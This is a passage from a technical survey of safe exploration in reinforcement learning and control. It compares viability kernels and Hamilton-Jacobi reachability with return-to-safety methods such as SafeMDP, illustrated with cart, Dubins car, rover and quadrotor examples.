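On a coarser grid, rounding can make a program mark two of the cart's lost states, (20, 2) and (10, 6), as viable. Suppose the program stores only every fifth position and only even velocities, and rounds each new position to the nearest one stored. From (20, 2) the cart's next position is 22, which is off the track, but the program rounds it to 20 and keeps the state. It then also keeps (10, 6). Under full braking from there, the cart goes through 16 and 20 to 22, but the program calculates that it goes through 15 and 20 and stops at 20.

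A more cautious program would accept an action only if the grid points on both sides of the next position remain in the set. For this cart, that rule never accepts a lost state, but it rejects some viable ones, such as (0, 8).

The guarantees differ between versions of the algorithm. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) reports that the grid version gives an inner approximation under certain technical assumptions, and that it converges to the true kernel as the spacing goes to zero. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* reports that without such assumptions, a computed kernel may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation and may include unsafe states. At any grid spacing, that paper's method overestimates the set of states that cannot avoid failure.

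A value function locates the boundary more precisely than a list of states does. If one grid point has the value 1 and the next has −3, interpolation puts the boundary a quarter of the way between them, whereas yes-or-no labels show only that it lies somewhere between them. But Mitchell and colleagues designed their method to be as accurate as possible rather than to err in a chosen direction, so the computed boundary can fall on either side of the true one. An average error of 3% of a cell therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular state near the boundary is classified correctly.

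Two sound programs can compute different sets for the same problem. On the four-dimensional chase, Weekly and Bayen's unsafe set was at first 7.1 to 7.5% smaller than the one from hj_reachability on the same grid. The programs smoothed the solution by different amounts and used different rules for values beyond the edge of the grid, which the unsafe set touched. Once the settings matched, the difference fell to 0.6% or less.

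For some systems, a finer grid doesn't solve the problem. If nearby paths converge as time runs forward, they spread apart when a program follows them backward, and small errors grow. Mitchell examines a circuit from chip design whose forward simulation is very stable. In a backward computation over a short interval, errors could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more. This error growth comes from the set itself, so another algorithm for computing the same set would not help.

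### Drawing the sets

With two state variables, a phase plane can show the whole set. After computing V(s), a program draws its contour lines, called level sets, each joining states of equal value. The zero level set is the boundary of the viability kernel, and the level sets for higher values lie inside it.

A flat picture cannot show every variable when there are three or more. A slice fixes all but two of them and shows the states that remain. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows such a slice for a car on a slippery road. One axis is the angle between where the car points and where it is going, and the other is how fast it is turning. The boundary between stable and unstable states depends on the car's forward speed, so the picture is valid for one speed only. It also shows only where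 the car is stable at that moment, so it depicts a constraint set and not a viability kernel.

The standard three-dimensional example is the Dubins car, which drives forward at constant speed and can only steer. Its state is (x, y, θ), where θ is the heading. Suppose its speed is 5 and it can turn at most 1 radian per unit of time, so its tightest turning circle has radius 5. Let g be the distance from the centre of a round obstacle and let h = 5 be the obstacle's radius. If the car is heading straight for the centre from a distance d, it does best to turn as hard as it can. The centre of its turning circle is then √(d² + 25) from the centre of the obstacle. That distance must be at least 10 to keep the two circles from overlapping, so d must be at least √75, or about 8.7.

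For a car heading right, the slice of the unsafe set is therefore the obstacle with a pointed region on its left, whose tip is 8.7 from the centre. Other headings give the same shape, rotated to match the heading. The slices form a twisted solid when stacked with θ as the vertical axis. Bansal and colleagues show a spiral of this kind in their tutorial.

In the two-vehicle chase, the slices also change shape with relative heading, as Mitchell and Tomlin (2002) explain in *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*. When both vehicles face the same way, the slice is the collision disc, because the evader can copy every turn of the pursuer and keep the distance constant. The slice is largest when the vehicles face in opposite directions. A display for pilots or controllers would show the slice for the current relative heading and would have to redraw it whenever either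 aircraft turned. A pursuer outside the displayed region can end up inside it because the region has changed.

### What a set projection hides

A set projection drops a variable altogether. The projection of the Dubins car's viability kernel onto x and y contains every position that is safe for at least one heading:

{ (x, y) : (x, y, θ) ∈ V for some θ }

This makes unsafe states look safe. At a distance of 7 from the obstacle's centre, a car driving away is safe, so the projection includes that position, even though a car heading for the centre from there cannot avoid a crash. The projection contains every position outside the obstacle, but only positions at least 8.7 from the centre are safe for every heading. Between 5 and 8.7, safety depends on the heading, which the picture does not show.

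Projecting the unsafe set instead is cautious. The projection contains every position that is unsafe for some heading, so a car outside it is safe whichever way it faces. Mitchell and Tomlin use this to save computing time by computing unsafe sets on several two-dimensional grids and treating the missing variable in each as a disturbance. A state counts as unsafe only if all these sets contain its projection. The result should overestimate the true unsafe set, but the overestimate can be large. For example, if the disturbance controlled the Dubins car's heading, it could always point the car at the obstacle, and the unsafe region in x and y would be a disc whose radius grew by 5 per unit of time.

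Projecting state-action pairs onto states is less misleading. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) computes the viability kernel this way. The program keeps a list of pairs (s, a) and a list of states that have at least one pair left. It repeatedly deletes every pair that leads outside the list of states and then updates that list, until the list stops changing. Requiring only one remaining pair is correct here because the agent can choose its action, whereas the car cannot choose its current heading.

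The list of states doesn't show how many safe actions the agent has in each one. For the cart, the list includes both (−8, 8) and (0, 8). At (−8, 8), three actions keep the cart in the viability kernel, but at (0, 8) only full braking does.

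## First view, that an agent needs a safe way back

On this view, an agent should enter a state only if it can return from there to a state it already knows is safe. An agent that explores will misjudge some states, and being able to return limits the harm to a detour. An agent that can't return is stuck with the result, and it also stops learning, because every state it has not yet visited is out of reach. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of skiers who avoid a slope that ends in a valley with no lift, even though the valley itself may be harmless.

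They also pointed to a gap in the exploration methods of the time. R-max, for example, gives the agent a bonus for actions it has not tried often enough, and is proven to learn to act well. The proof assumes that the system is ergodic, so that the agent can undo any mistake. Few physical systems are ergodic. For instance, a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot fly back to where it took off.

### Safety as the chance of getting home

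Moldovan and Abbeel therefore made ergodicity itself the safety requirement. The agent leaves a home state s₀ under an outbound policy. At a random time T somebody recalls it, perhaps because fuel is running low, and it switches to a return policy. The outbound policy is safe at a chosen level, say 0.9, if some return policy satisfies

Pr(the agent gets back to s₀ after the recall at time T) ≥ 0.9

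The agent has a belief, a probability distribution over possible transition functions, and the probability above averages over that belief as well as over chance in the agent's motion. The agent must use the same return policy whichever transition function is the true one. Suppose it knows that one of two paths from a state leads home, but not which one. Going to that state is then unsafe, because the agent could take the wrong path.

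The agent also can't average the possible worlds into one model, because that can overstate its chance of returning. Suppose a rover assigns a 50% chance to its wheels being able to climb out of a certain crater. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.5, so ten attempts almost always get it out. In reality, either every attempt works or none does, so the chance of return stays at 0.5. The safety condition applies to whole policies rather than single states, because a safe plan and an unsafe one can pass through the same state.

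Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any policy meets this definition is NP-hard, so no fast general method is expected. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. For a move that succeeds with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches 0.5 when p is one half. The result never exceeds the true chance of return, so every policy that passes is safe, but the condition also rejects some safe policies.

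Planning then splits into two standard problems. The agent first finds the best return policy from every state, then finds the outbound policy that explores most while keeping the chance of return above the chosen level. It solves both again after every step because each step brings new information. The penalty can make the agent too cautious. In one small grid, the agent had a 0.8 chance of returning after a certain move, but it took that move only when the required level was 0.6 or lower, because the method counted failure as twice as likely as it was.

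In their grid worlds, every square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. On randomly generated grids, the agent with the safety constraint uncovered more of the map than one without it, which kept getting stuck. They then simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a 2 by 1 kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The table gives the drop in entropy, which measures how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed.

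| Required chance of return | Drop in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The rover with no constraint soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint based on the averaged model without penalties did as badly, even at a level of 0.98. At 1.0, safe exploration was impossible. These figures support the claim that a way back helps exploration, since the rover gathered eleven times as much information with even a loose requirement as with none. But a strict requirement limited what it learned, which at 0.98 was about a fifth of what it learned at 0.70.

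### Returning only through certified states

SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, avoids most of this computation by separating the search for return routes from the estimation of safety, which Moldovan and Abbeel treated together. The transition function f is known and deterministic, so the agent can find return routes by graph search. It has to estimate only the safety function g statistically.

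Certified(S), defined earlier, adds to S every state that the Lipschitz constant L guarantees to be safe when the agent knows g on S to within ε. Two more operators describe movement:

Reach(S) = S ∪ { f(s, a) : s ∈ S and a is any action }

Back(Y, S) = S ∪ { s ∈ Y : some path from s stays in Y until it enters S }

The agent may add a state to S only if it passes all three tests:

Expand(S) = Certified(S) ∩ Reach(S) ∩ Back(Certified(S), S)

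The route back may run through certified states that the agent has not yet visited.

A corridor of five cells can illustrate each test. The cells are one unit apart, and at each step the agent can stay put or move one cell left or right. Cell 1 is a pit, which the agent can enter from cell 2 but cannot leave. Let h = 0, L = 1, ε = 0.5 and the starting set S = {2}. Since g(2) = 3, the agent can count on a value of at least 2.5 at cell 2. g can fall by at most 1 per cell, so every cell within two cells of cell 2 is certified.

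| Cell | True g | Certified | Within one step | Certified way back | After one expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes | No | Left out |
| 2 | 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | In the set already |
| 3 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Added |
| 4 | 1.4 | Yes | No | Yes | Left out for now |
| 5 | 0.6 | No | No | No | Left out |

A second expansion, starting from {2, 3}, adds cell 4. A third adds nothing, because the agent can count on only 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 at cell 4, which does not cover the one unit to cell 5. The limit is therefore {2, 3, 4}. If ε were 0, cell 4 would certify cell 5 and the limit would be {2, 3, 4, 5}. Neither limit contains the pit, although the pit satisfies the constraint and the agent could stay there unharmed forever. Those who hold that an agent only needs to be able to avoid failure would include it.

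Write Explorable_ε(S₀) for the limit that repeated expansion reaches from the safe seed S₀, and Explorable₀(S₀) for the limit when ε is 0.

### How the agent chooses where to measure

A real agent does not know g to within ε at the start, so SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process to compute a confidence interval [l(s), u(s)] for every state. The certification test uses l(s) in place of g(s) − ε. SafeMDP intersects each new interval with all the earlier ones, so u(s) never increases and l(s) never decreases. A certified state therefore stays certified.

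Measuring everywhere would waste time, so the agent looks for expanders. An expander is a state in the current set where a reading as high as u(s) would certify at least one new state. Suppose that in the corridor the interval is 2.7 to 3.3 for cell 2 and 1.2 to 3.2 for cell 3, which the agent has not visited. The lower end at cell 2 certifies cells 1, 3 and 4, leaving only cell 5 uncertified. A reading of 3.2 at cell 3 or 3.3 at cell 2 would certify cell 5, since 3.2 − 2 and 3.3 − 3 are both above 0, so both cells are expanders. The agent goes to cell 3 because a measurement there gives more information, as the interval is 2.0 wide compared with 0.6 at cell 2.

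The agent travels to its next measurement by the shortest path through certified states. The return condition ensures that such a path always exists. Turchetta and colleagues prove that if the agent can get from any state in the seed to any other without leaving the seed, then it can also get from any state in the enlarged set to any other through certified states. The agent stops when no expanders remain or when the widest interval among them is at most ε.

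Their main theorem covers both safety and completeness. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state along the agent's path satisfies the constraint, and after a finite number of measurements

Explorable_ε(S₀) ⊆ explored set ⊆ Explorable₀(S₀)

In the corridor, the agent will find cells 2, 3 and 4, may or may not find cell 5, and will never drop into the pit. The number of measurements t that suffices is the smallest with

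t / (βₜγₜ) ≥ C · |Explorable₀(S₀)| / ε²

where C depends on the noise and γₜ is the most information that t measurements can give about g. Halving ε thus requires at least about four times as many measurements. The factor βₜ, which sets the width of the intervals, has to be

βₜ = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ)

where B, like L, is a bound on the roughness of g that the agent's designer has to get right. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process in this scheme with a faster estimator.

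### The test on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP at the same Martian coordinates as Moldovan and Abbeel, on a patch of 120 by 70 metres. Both teams modelled the same rover and cited the same engineering guide, but they assumed very different slope limits. Moldovan and Abbeel let the rover climb slopes of up to 5 degrees, beyond which it might slip, whereas Turchetta and colleagues put its limit at 30 degrees and set the safety threshold at 25.

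The rover starts on fairly flat ground at the top centre of the patch. A hill too steep to climb lies to its right, and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave lies at the bottom right. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until the rover first attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and went around the crater. It left some safe moves near the rim unexplored because it would have needed more data to certify them.

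One comparison method kept the threshold but dropped the return condition. The rover soon reached a place from which no safe path led to its next target, so it explored very little. Like the skier in the valley, it was intact but could not continue.

Another method kept the return condition but dropped the threshold. The rover's transition function connects every square to its neighbours as if Mars were flat, and the slopes appear only in g. Without the threshold, every square therefore met the return condition. The rover drove across the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move. To avoid this, the agent has to check that it can return using only certified moves.

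A rover that chose its moves at random also eventually attempted an unsafe one. Another rover obeyed both conditions but ignored expanders and measured wherever it was most uncertain. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues fixed βₜ at 2 instead of using the theorem's confidence factor. Their formula takes the square root of βₜ, so the interval extends about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the model is right, the true value lies below the interval about 8% of the time. With δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula would give more than 480 standard deviations by the 525th measurement, even if γₜ were only 1. They chose the smaller, fixed factor to aim for safety in each iteration only, because a guarantee over the whole run makes the agent very conservative.

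They also certified moves directly from the intervals, without the Lipschitz constant, and had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and reasonable coverage. The five-degree margin also helped by letting the rover climb about 11 centimetres more per metre than the threshold permits. The test is therefore good evidence that an agent needs both the threshold and the return condition, at least on terrain with a crater. It provides little evidence of how often an agent with these settings would fail on other terrain.

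### When safe ground does not stay safe

An agent that retreats to a known safe state needs that state to still be safe when it arrives. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, consider a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where the sunlit area changes over days. Safety then depends on time as well as place, and the agent must keep the safety value g(t, s) at or above a threshold h at every step t. Their Gaussian process takes time as an additional input, so recent measurements count for more than old ones.

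The agent now needs a way into the set that will be safe at the next step. That set in turn depends on the one after it, so the definition is circular. Wachi and colleagues replace it with a cautious estimate based on measurements up to step t − 1. A state s belongs to the estimate if some state s′ in the previous safe set has

l(s′) − L_s · d(s, s′) − 2L_t ≥ h

where L_s bounds how fast g changes per unit of distance and L_t how fast it changes per step. The factor of 2 covers the two steps from t − 1 to t + 1. The agent may enter a state if the state belongs to this estimate or if one action leads from it into the estimate.

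This is much weaker than requiring a safe path back to the starting point. It gives the agent a safe state to be in at the next step, which Wachi and colleagues present as reducing the risk of getting stuck. The agent may never return to its starting point, so the requirement is close to merely avoiding failure.

The method had no failures on 100 random 20-by-20 grids with safety values that changed over time, while a version that assumed safety was constant had 36. The method found 43% of the safe states, and every state it classified as safe was safe. The other version found 28%, and 22% of the states it classified as safe were not.

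A second test used real images of a square kilometre near the lunar south pole, with brightness as the safety function. Over a simulated 15 days, the method took no unsafe actions, while the version that ignored time took 17 unsafe actions. However, the method found only 24% of the safe states. The changes in this test were also gradual, because the team produced 200 maps by interpolating between five images. The test therefore included no hazards that appear between one step and the next, which no bound like L_t could cover.

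### When the agent has to learn where its actions lead

SafeMDP is given f from the start and uses it to search for return routes. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) drops this assumption. Its agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous but not where its actions lead, and the outcomes are partly random.

The agent learns about risky actions from safe ones that resemble them. The paper's example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. A step has the same effect on both ropes, so practice on the low one provides a model of the high one. The designer has to supply these analogies and a bound on how much the outcome probabilities of two analogous actions can differ.

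An action in a given state counts as safe if some policy then brings the agent back to the seed with probability 1 and never takes a dangerous action. This excludes what Roderick and colleagues call "safe islands", regions where the agent could stay unharmed but could not leave. They exclude these islands because an agent stuck on one might earn little reward forever, and they want to prove that the agent ends up doing nearly as well as it safely can.

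A probability of exactly 1 is hard to guarantee for an agent that learns from samples, because the agent has to know every state an action could lead to. It becomes possible under the assumption that every possible outcome has at least some known probability τ. If τ is 0.1, the chance that a given possible outcome fails to appear in 100 trials is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

They also assume that, for any safe action at the edge of the current safe set, the set already contains a close enough analogue of every action on a route back. This is their most demanding assumption, because it in effect requires the agent to be able to practise every return before it needs one.

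Under these assumptions, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. They contrast this with a guarantee that covers each step separately. If every step carries even a small fixed risk, an agent that runs long enough is certain to fail. SafeMDP's Mars experiment, which used a fixed confidence factor, had only the weaker, per-step guarantee. They also prove a limit on the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best policy that stays within the safe set.

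Their algorithm, called Analogous Safe-state Exploration, works out which path to the goal would be best if the unknowns turned out well, and explores only as much as it needs to certify that path. In tests on a grid of islands surrounded by dangerous squares and on a simple platform game, it reached no unsafe states. R-max, which ignores safety, reached an average of 5,016 unsafe states on the grid and 542 in the game, although it could use the same analogies. Roderick and colleagues also tested versions of the older methods that they confined to the certified set. These were safe too, but took many more poor actions before they learned the task.

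### When the agent slips

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of its movements but has to learn g, as in SafeMDP. A rover on sand, for example, may know how likely it is to skid but not where it will end up. When motion is random, a planned route back is not enough, because the agent may slip off it.

Their program starts with the certified states where some action may bring the agent closer to the known safe set without any risk of leaving the certified states. A slip could still leave the agent in a certified state with no way back, like the pit in the corridor, so the program discards such states and repeats the calculation on the rest until nothing changes. The agent is certain to get back eventually from any state in the final set, because it never leaves that set and always has another chance.

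The agent must also be able to reach a state safely. Suppose that in the corridor, an attempt to move right from cell 2 sends the agent left into the pit one time in ten. Cell 3 still has a safe way back, since moves from there work as before, but the agent must not try to get there from cell 2. Shinde and colleagues allow a move only if every possible outcome is in the set of states with a guaranteed return.

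Shinde and colleagues tested their method in 80 trials across eight simulated environments, where the agent made its intended move only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. The agent reached its goal in every trial without breaking the constraint. They compared the method with GoOSE, a successor to SafeMDP that heads for a goal and assumes that moves go as planned. GoOSE reached the goal in 35% of the trials and broke the constraint in the other 65%, even though the researchers had modified it to recheck each intended move before making it.

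They gave up the guarantee of return when they moved from a grid to continuous space, where keeping track of complicated sets takes too much computation. Over 425 runs, the agent reached its goal in 70%, broke the constraint in 7%, and did neither in 23%. GoOSE reached the goal in 42% and broke the constraint in 50%. They acknowledge that an agent without a guaranteed return can get stuck, but excessive caution probably stopped the agent more often than dead ends did. When they let the agent lower its confidence factor whenever it ran out of targets, only about 2% of runs ended with neither outcome, while violations rose to 10%.

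Shinde and colleagues also lost the guarantee when a robot arm had to push between objects of unknown weight without tipping any of them more than about 18 degrees. The program computes a safe set for each object and keeps the states common to all of them. As the objects move, that shared set can shrink and cut off the way back. In 55 simulated trials, the arm still reached the far side of the table 76 to 82% of the time, depending on the amount of randomness assumed in the program, with violations in at most 4% of trials. The team plans to restore the return condition for both continuous space and moving objects in later work.

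## Second view, that it is enough to be able to avoid failure

On this view, an agent may enter any state from which it can avoid failure forever, whether or not it can return. These states form the viability kernel V. An agent that leaves V will eventually fail whatever it does, so no safe rule can permit states outside V. A rule that also requires the agent to be able to return permits the same states or fewer, and an agent that knew the dynamics could avoid failure from any state in V that this rule excludes.

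Some of those states are worth entering. A rover that lands on Mars can't take off again, so under a strict return rule it would have to stay in orbit. Whether the agent has returned also depends on how much detail the state includes. If the cart's state included its remaining fuel, and every change of velocity burned some, the cart could never get back to (0, 0) with a full tank. The designer would have to add states with less fuel to the seed before the agent could go anywhere. Viability doesn't have this problem, since a cart at rest with an empty tank is still safe.

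In the toy spaceship example of Heim and colleagues, the ship can fall or fire its thrusters at one of two levels. If it sinks to state 3, it can never climb back, but it can still avoid failure. Sinking to state 3 is therefore allowed for an agent that only has to avoid failure, but not for one that must be able to return to state 1.

### Counting the actions that remain

Heim and colleagues also measure how much room for error a state leaves. Their safety measure Λ(s) is the number of actions that keep the agent in the viability kernel:

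Λ(s) = number of actions a with f(s, a) ∈ V

If the actions form a continuous range, Λ(s) is the length or volume of the viable part. A state is viable exactly when Λ(s) is above zero. On the cart, this measure ranks states quite differently from the safety value g:

| State | Safety value g | Viable actions | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 15 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 5 |
| (20, 0) | 0 | −2, −1, 0 | 3 |
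| (−8, 8) | 7 | −2, −1, 0 | 3 |
| (0, 8) | 7 | −2 | 1 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | none | 0 |

In state 3, the spaceship has only one viable action. That action must keep it in state 3, since states 1 and 2 are out of reach and the other states lead to a crash. The ship is safe there, but the agent can no longer try anything else without crashing.

Heim and colleagues conclude that an agent can indefinitely keep Λ above any level it has reached, but this isn't true in general. If a state has three viable actions and all of them lead to a state with only one viable action, Λ must fall at the next step. The claim is correct for level zero, because there it just restates the definition of viability.

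*Viability of Future Actions* connects the number of viable actions, Λ(s), to entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over its actions. A safe agent's entropy in state s is at most ln Λ(s). In the cart example, this limit is 1.61 at (0, 0) and zero at (0, 8), where only one action is viable. An agent that earns extra reward for entropy therefore tends to avoid states with few viable actions. In a grid world with a cliff, a larger entropy bonus made the agent prefer a longer path further from the edge. The bonus protects a trained agent against slips, but does not prevent accidents while the agent is still learning.

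### Learning the count by trial and error

Computing Λ directly requires the transition function f. Heim and colleagues let the agent estimate Λ without knowing f or which states are failures. For each state and action, the agent stores an estimate of Λ at the next state. If the action ends in failure, the agent sets this estimate to 0. Otherwise, it sets it to its current estimate of Λ at the state it reached.

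Zeros then spread backwards from failures. In the toy example, all three actions from state 4 lead to the crash. Once the agent has tried all three, the estimate for state 4 is 0, and any later move into state 4 also gets a 0. Without some way to generalize, the agent needs three crashes to learn that failure is unavoidable from this one state. Heim and colleagues prove that the estimates for all unviable actions in a finite system reach zero if the agent keeps sampling every state and action at random forever. That sampling includes repeated crashes, so the result doesn't help when a crash would destroy a real spaceship.

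To reduce the number of failures, the program uses a Gaussian process, so that each result also informs the estimates for similar states and actions. It keeps two estimates of the viable set, one optimistic and one cautious. It uses the optimistic estimate to update Λ, because an action wrongly marked as unviable could otherwise stay marked that way. It chooses actions from the cautious estimate, picking the one whose viability is most uncertain. If that estimate includes no available action, the program takes the one most likely to be safe. After a failure, the simulation restarts from a state in the cautious estimate.

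They tested this on a continuous version of the spaceship, in which s measures how far the ship has sunk and the ground is at s = 2:

ds/dt = 0.1 + tanh(0.75·s) − a

The thrust a is at most 0.5, which balances gravity at s ≈ 0.565. Below that point the ship cannot avoid crashing, although it still has most of the way to fall. The team deliberately gave the program a poor starting estimate of the viable set, most of which lay outside the true set. After 250 samples the estimate was close to the true set, and the failure rate was 8%, or about 20 crashes.

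The other test used a simulated running robot, a mass on a springy leg, which chose its leg angle once per stride. Falling over or reversing direction counted as failure. After 500 samples, the program had learned a cautious set that covered nearly all of the viable set, again with 8% failures. Many of these failures occurred at an edge where the safety measure drops suddenly, whereas the Gaussian process assumes it changes smoothly.

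Heim and colleagues recommend the method for robots whose failures are "costly but not critical". With it, an agent can learn viability without a model, but an agent that has to crash 20 times to learn which states let it avoid crashing hasn't explored safely in the sense used here. To avoid failures from the start, the agent needs some knowledge of the dynamics.

### When the dynamics are uncertain

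Suppose the agent knows f except for a disturbance d, which may take any value in a range D(s). The disturbance can stand for wind or for errors in the model. A set K inside the constraint set is robustly viable if

for every s ∈ K, some action a has f(s, a, d) ∈ K for every d ∈ D(s)

The agent has to choose its action before it knows which disturbance it will meet, so that one action has to work for every disturbance still possible. The largest set of states in which the agent can always find such an action replaces the viability kernel.

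On the cart, let a disturbance of −1, 0 or 1 alter the velocity at each step:

p′ = p + v, v′ = v + u + d

The agent can still brake by 2, but the disturbance may cancel half of that, so the agent can rely on slowing by only 1. The stopping distance from velocity v becomes v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2. From velocity 8 the cart now needs 36 units instead of 20, which leaves 5 viable positions instead of 21. The highest viable speed falls from 11 to 8, and the number of viable states falls from 621 to 457. The same reduction applies if the agent doesn't know whether such a disturbance exists. If it could establish that d is always zero, it would regain the 164 lost states.

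Some methods also limit how many steps ahead they check for failure. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes a state if failure within a fixed number of steps is very likely whatever the agent does. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a sequence of sets for increasingly long horizons, and these sets shrink towards the viability kernel. Neither definition requires the agent to be able to return to an earlier state.

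### Learning the disturbance bound in flight

If a designer chooses D(s) by hand, a wide range may leave a very small safe set or none, and a narrow one may not contain the real disturbance. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) proposed learning the range from data. The program subtracts the motion predicted by the known part of the model from the observed motion, and treats the difference as a measurement of d. A Gaussian process gives a mean and a standard deviation for d at every grid point, and the program uses the mean plus or minus two standard deviations as D(s).

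The program uses this range to compute the value function V(s), assuming the worst disturbance at every moment. While V(s) is positive, the learning controller may take any action. When V(s) reaches zero, a safety controller takes over and applies the action that raises V(s) the most.

The learned range D(s) can still be wrong, so the program also checks it during operation. If D(s) is correct along the boundary of the region where V(s) ≥ α, which is a level set of V, the safety controller can keep the system inside that region, even if D(s) is wrong everywhere else. One such boundary between the current state and failure is enough. When a measured disturbance comes close to the edge of its predicted range, the program therefore stops relying on the outer part of the safe set and shrinks the permitted region to the one bounded by the current level set.

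The team tested this on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, flying up and down indoors. They gave its model a disturbance range one-tenth as wide as one that had worked in an earlier flight. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground twice. With the check, it detected the mismatch, retreated to the height and speed that were safest according to its model, and computed a new safe set without a collision.

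They also simulated a cart that had to swing up a pole without leaving a one-metre track. When they added a penalty for low V(s) to the learner's objective, it learned the task faster and the safety controller had to intervene less often. The safety controller prevents accidents by itself, but without the penalty, nothing in the objective discourages the learner from heading for the boundary.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, extended the method and flew three more experiments:

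- A quadrotor began in mid-air with an untrained controller, whose first command was zero thrust. It fell until the safety controller applied full thrust near the floor. After about a minute the learner could roughly follow its target heights, and it never crashed. The interventions slowed learning, because the algorithm could learn only from its own commands.
- A quadrotor began with a cautious disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s² and learned a new one in flight. The safe set it computed from the first 10 seconds of data was too large. The online check noticed that the measurements didn't fit and kept the vehicle away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the program computed a set between the first two in size, and the interventions for lack of confidence stopped.
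- After 45 seconds of flight, the team switched on a fan that the model knew nothing about. With the check, the quadrotor avoided the disturbed air near the floor. Without it, the vehicle struck the ground repeatedly.

The online check prevented crashes in these flights, but the mathematical guarantee is weaker than the flights might suggest. Fisac and colleagues chose a range that contains the disturbance with 95% probability at each state taken separately, whereas the level-set result requires the range to be correct along a whole boundary at once. They could calculate such a joint probability for only about 25 points, so in flight they checked only the current state, which they call a "useful heuristic effort".

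Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, deal with this gap. They widen the intervals until the true dynamics lie inside all of them at once with a chosen probability. They also need no hand-made model, and the uncertainty may depend on the action as well as the state. They offer two ways to set the width. One covers every state and action in a continuous range, and the other covers only the grid points that the solver uses. In a test with two state variables and 100 noise-free measurements, they compared the computed set with the true one:

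| Permitted chance of error | True safe set recovered, full range | True safe set recovered, grid points only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.8% | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 63.0% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 54.5% | 70.9% |
| 0.001 | 48.7% | 68.3% |

For a 10% chance of error, the intervals had to extend 6.45 standard deviations for the full range and 4.73 for the grid points, compared with about 2 in the quadrotor experiments. The test favoured the method, because Oh and colleagues drew the true dynamics from the same Gaussian process that the program assumed, and they required safety for only one unit of time. Even so, a strict guarantee over the full range excluded half of the safe states.

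### Requiring a return to rest

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use a stricter test than viability. Their agent has to be able to come back to a chosen resting state, such as a pendulum balancing upright. They prove this with a Lyapunov function W, which is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. If a policy π satisfies

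W(f(s, π(s))) < W(s) for every s with 0 < W(s) ≤ c

then W falls at every step, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. Every path that starts where W(s) ≤ c stays there and converges to the resting state. Such a set is called a region of attraction.

For the cart, a simple counterpart is W(s), the number of steps until the agent is at rest in the middle if it brakes to a standstill and then creeps back there. W falls by one at each step, and all 621 viable states belong to the region of attraction. In other systems, the test excludes viable states. For example, the Dubins car can circle safely forever but has no resting state, because it always drives at constant speed.

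When f is uncertain, so is the value of W after the next step. The program uses a Gaussian process to compute an upper limit for that value and checks on a grid that the limit is below W(s), with an extra margin for the states between grid points. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had already estimated such a region through experiments on the system itself, and Berkenkamp and colleagues added a way to improve the policy at the same time.

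To explore, the agent may take an action that raises W if the upper limit on W at the next state is no higher than c, because the current policy can bring it back from there. Among these actions, the agent tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. The new measurement narrows the intervals, and the program then looks for a policy with a larger region of attraction. As with SafeMDP, an idealized version eventually finds everything that an agent with knowledge to accuracy ε could certify, and with high probability it never leaves the true region of attraction. The proof assumes that the agent can reach any state in the region that it selects for measurement.

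The experiment used a simulated pendulum whose motor was too weak to bring it upright once it had leaned too far. The program started from a model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, a small neural network controlled the pendulum much better than the initial policy and had a larger region of attraction. The pendulum never fell, and the estimated region lay inside the true one. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the confidence factor at 2 because the theoretical value was too cautious, so their guarantee applied to each state separately, as in SafeMDP's Mars rover test.

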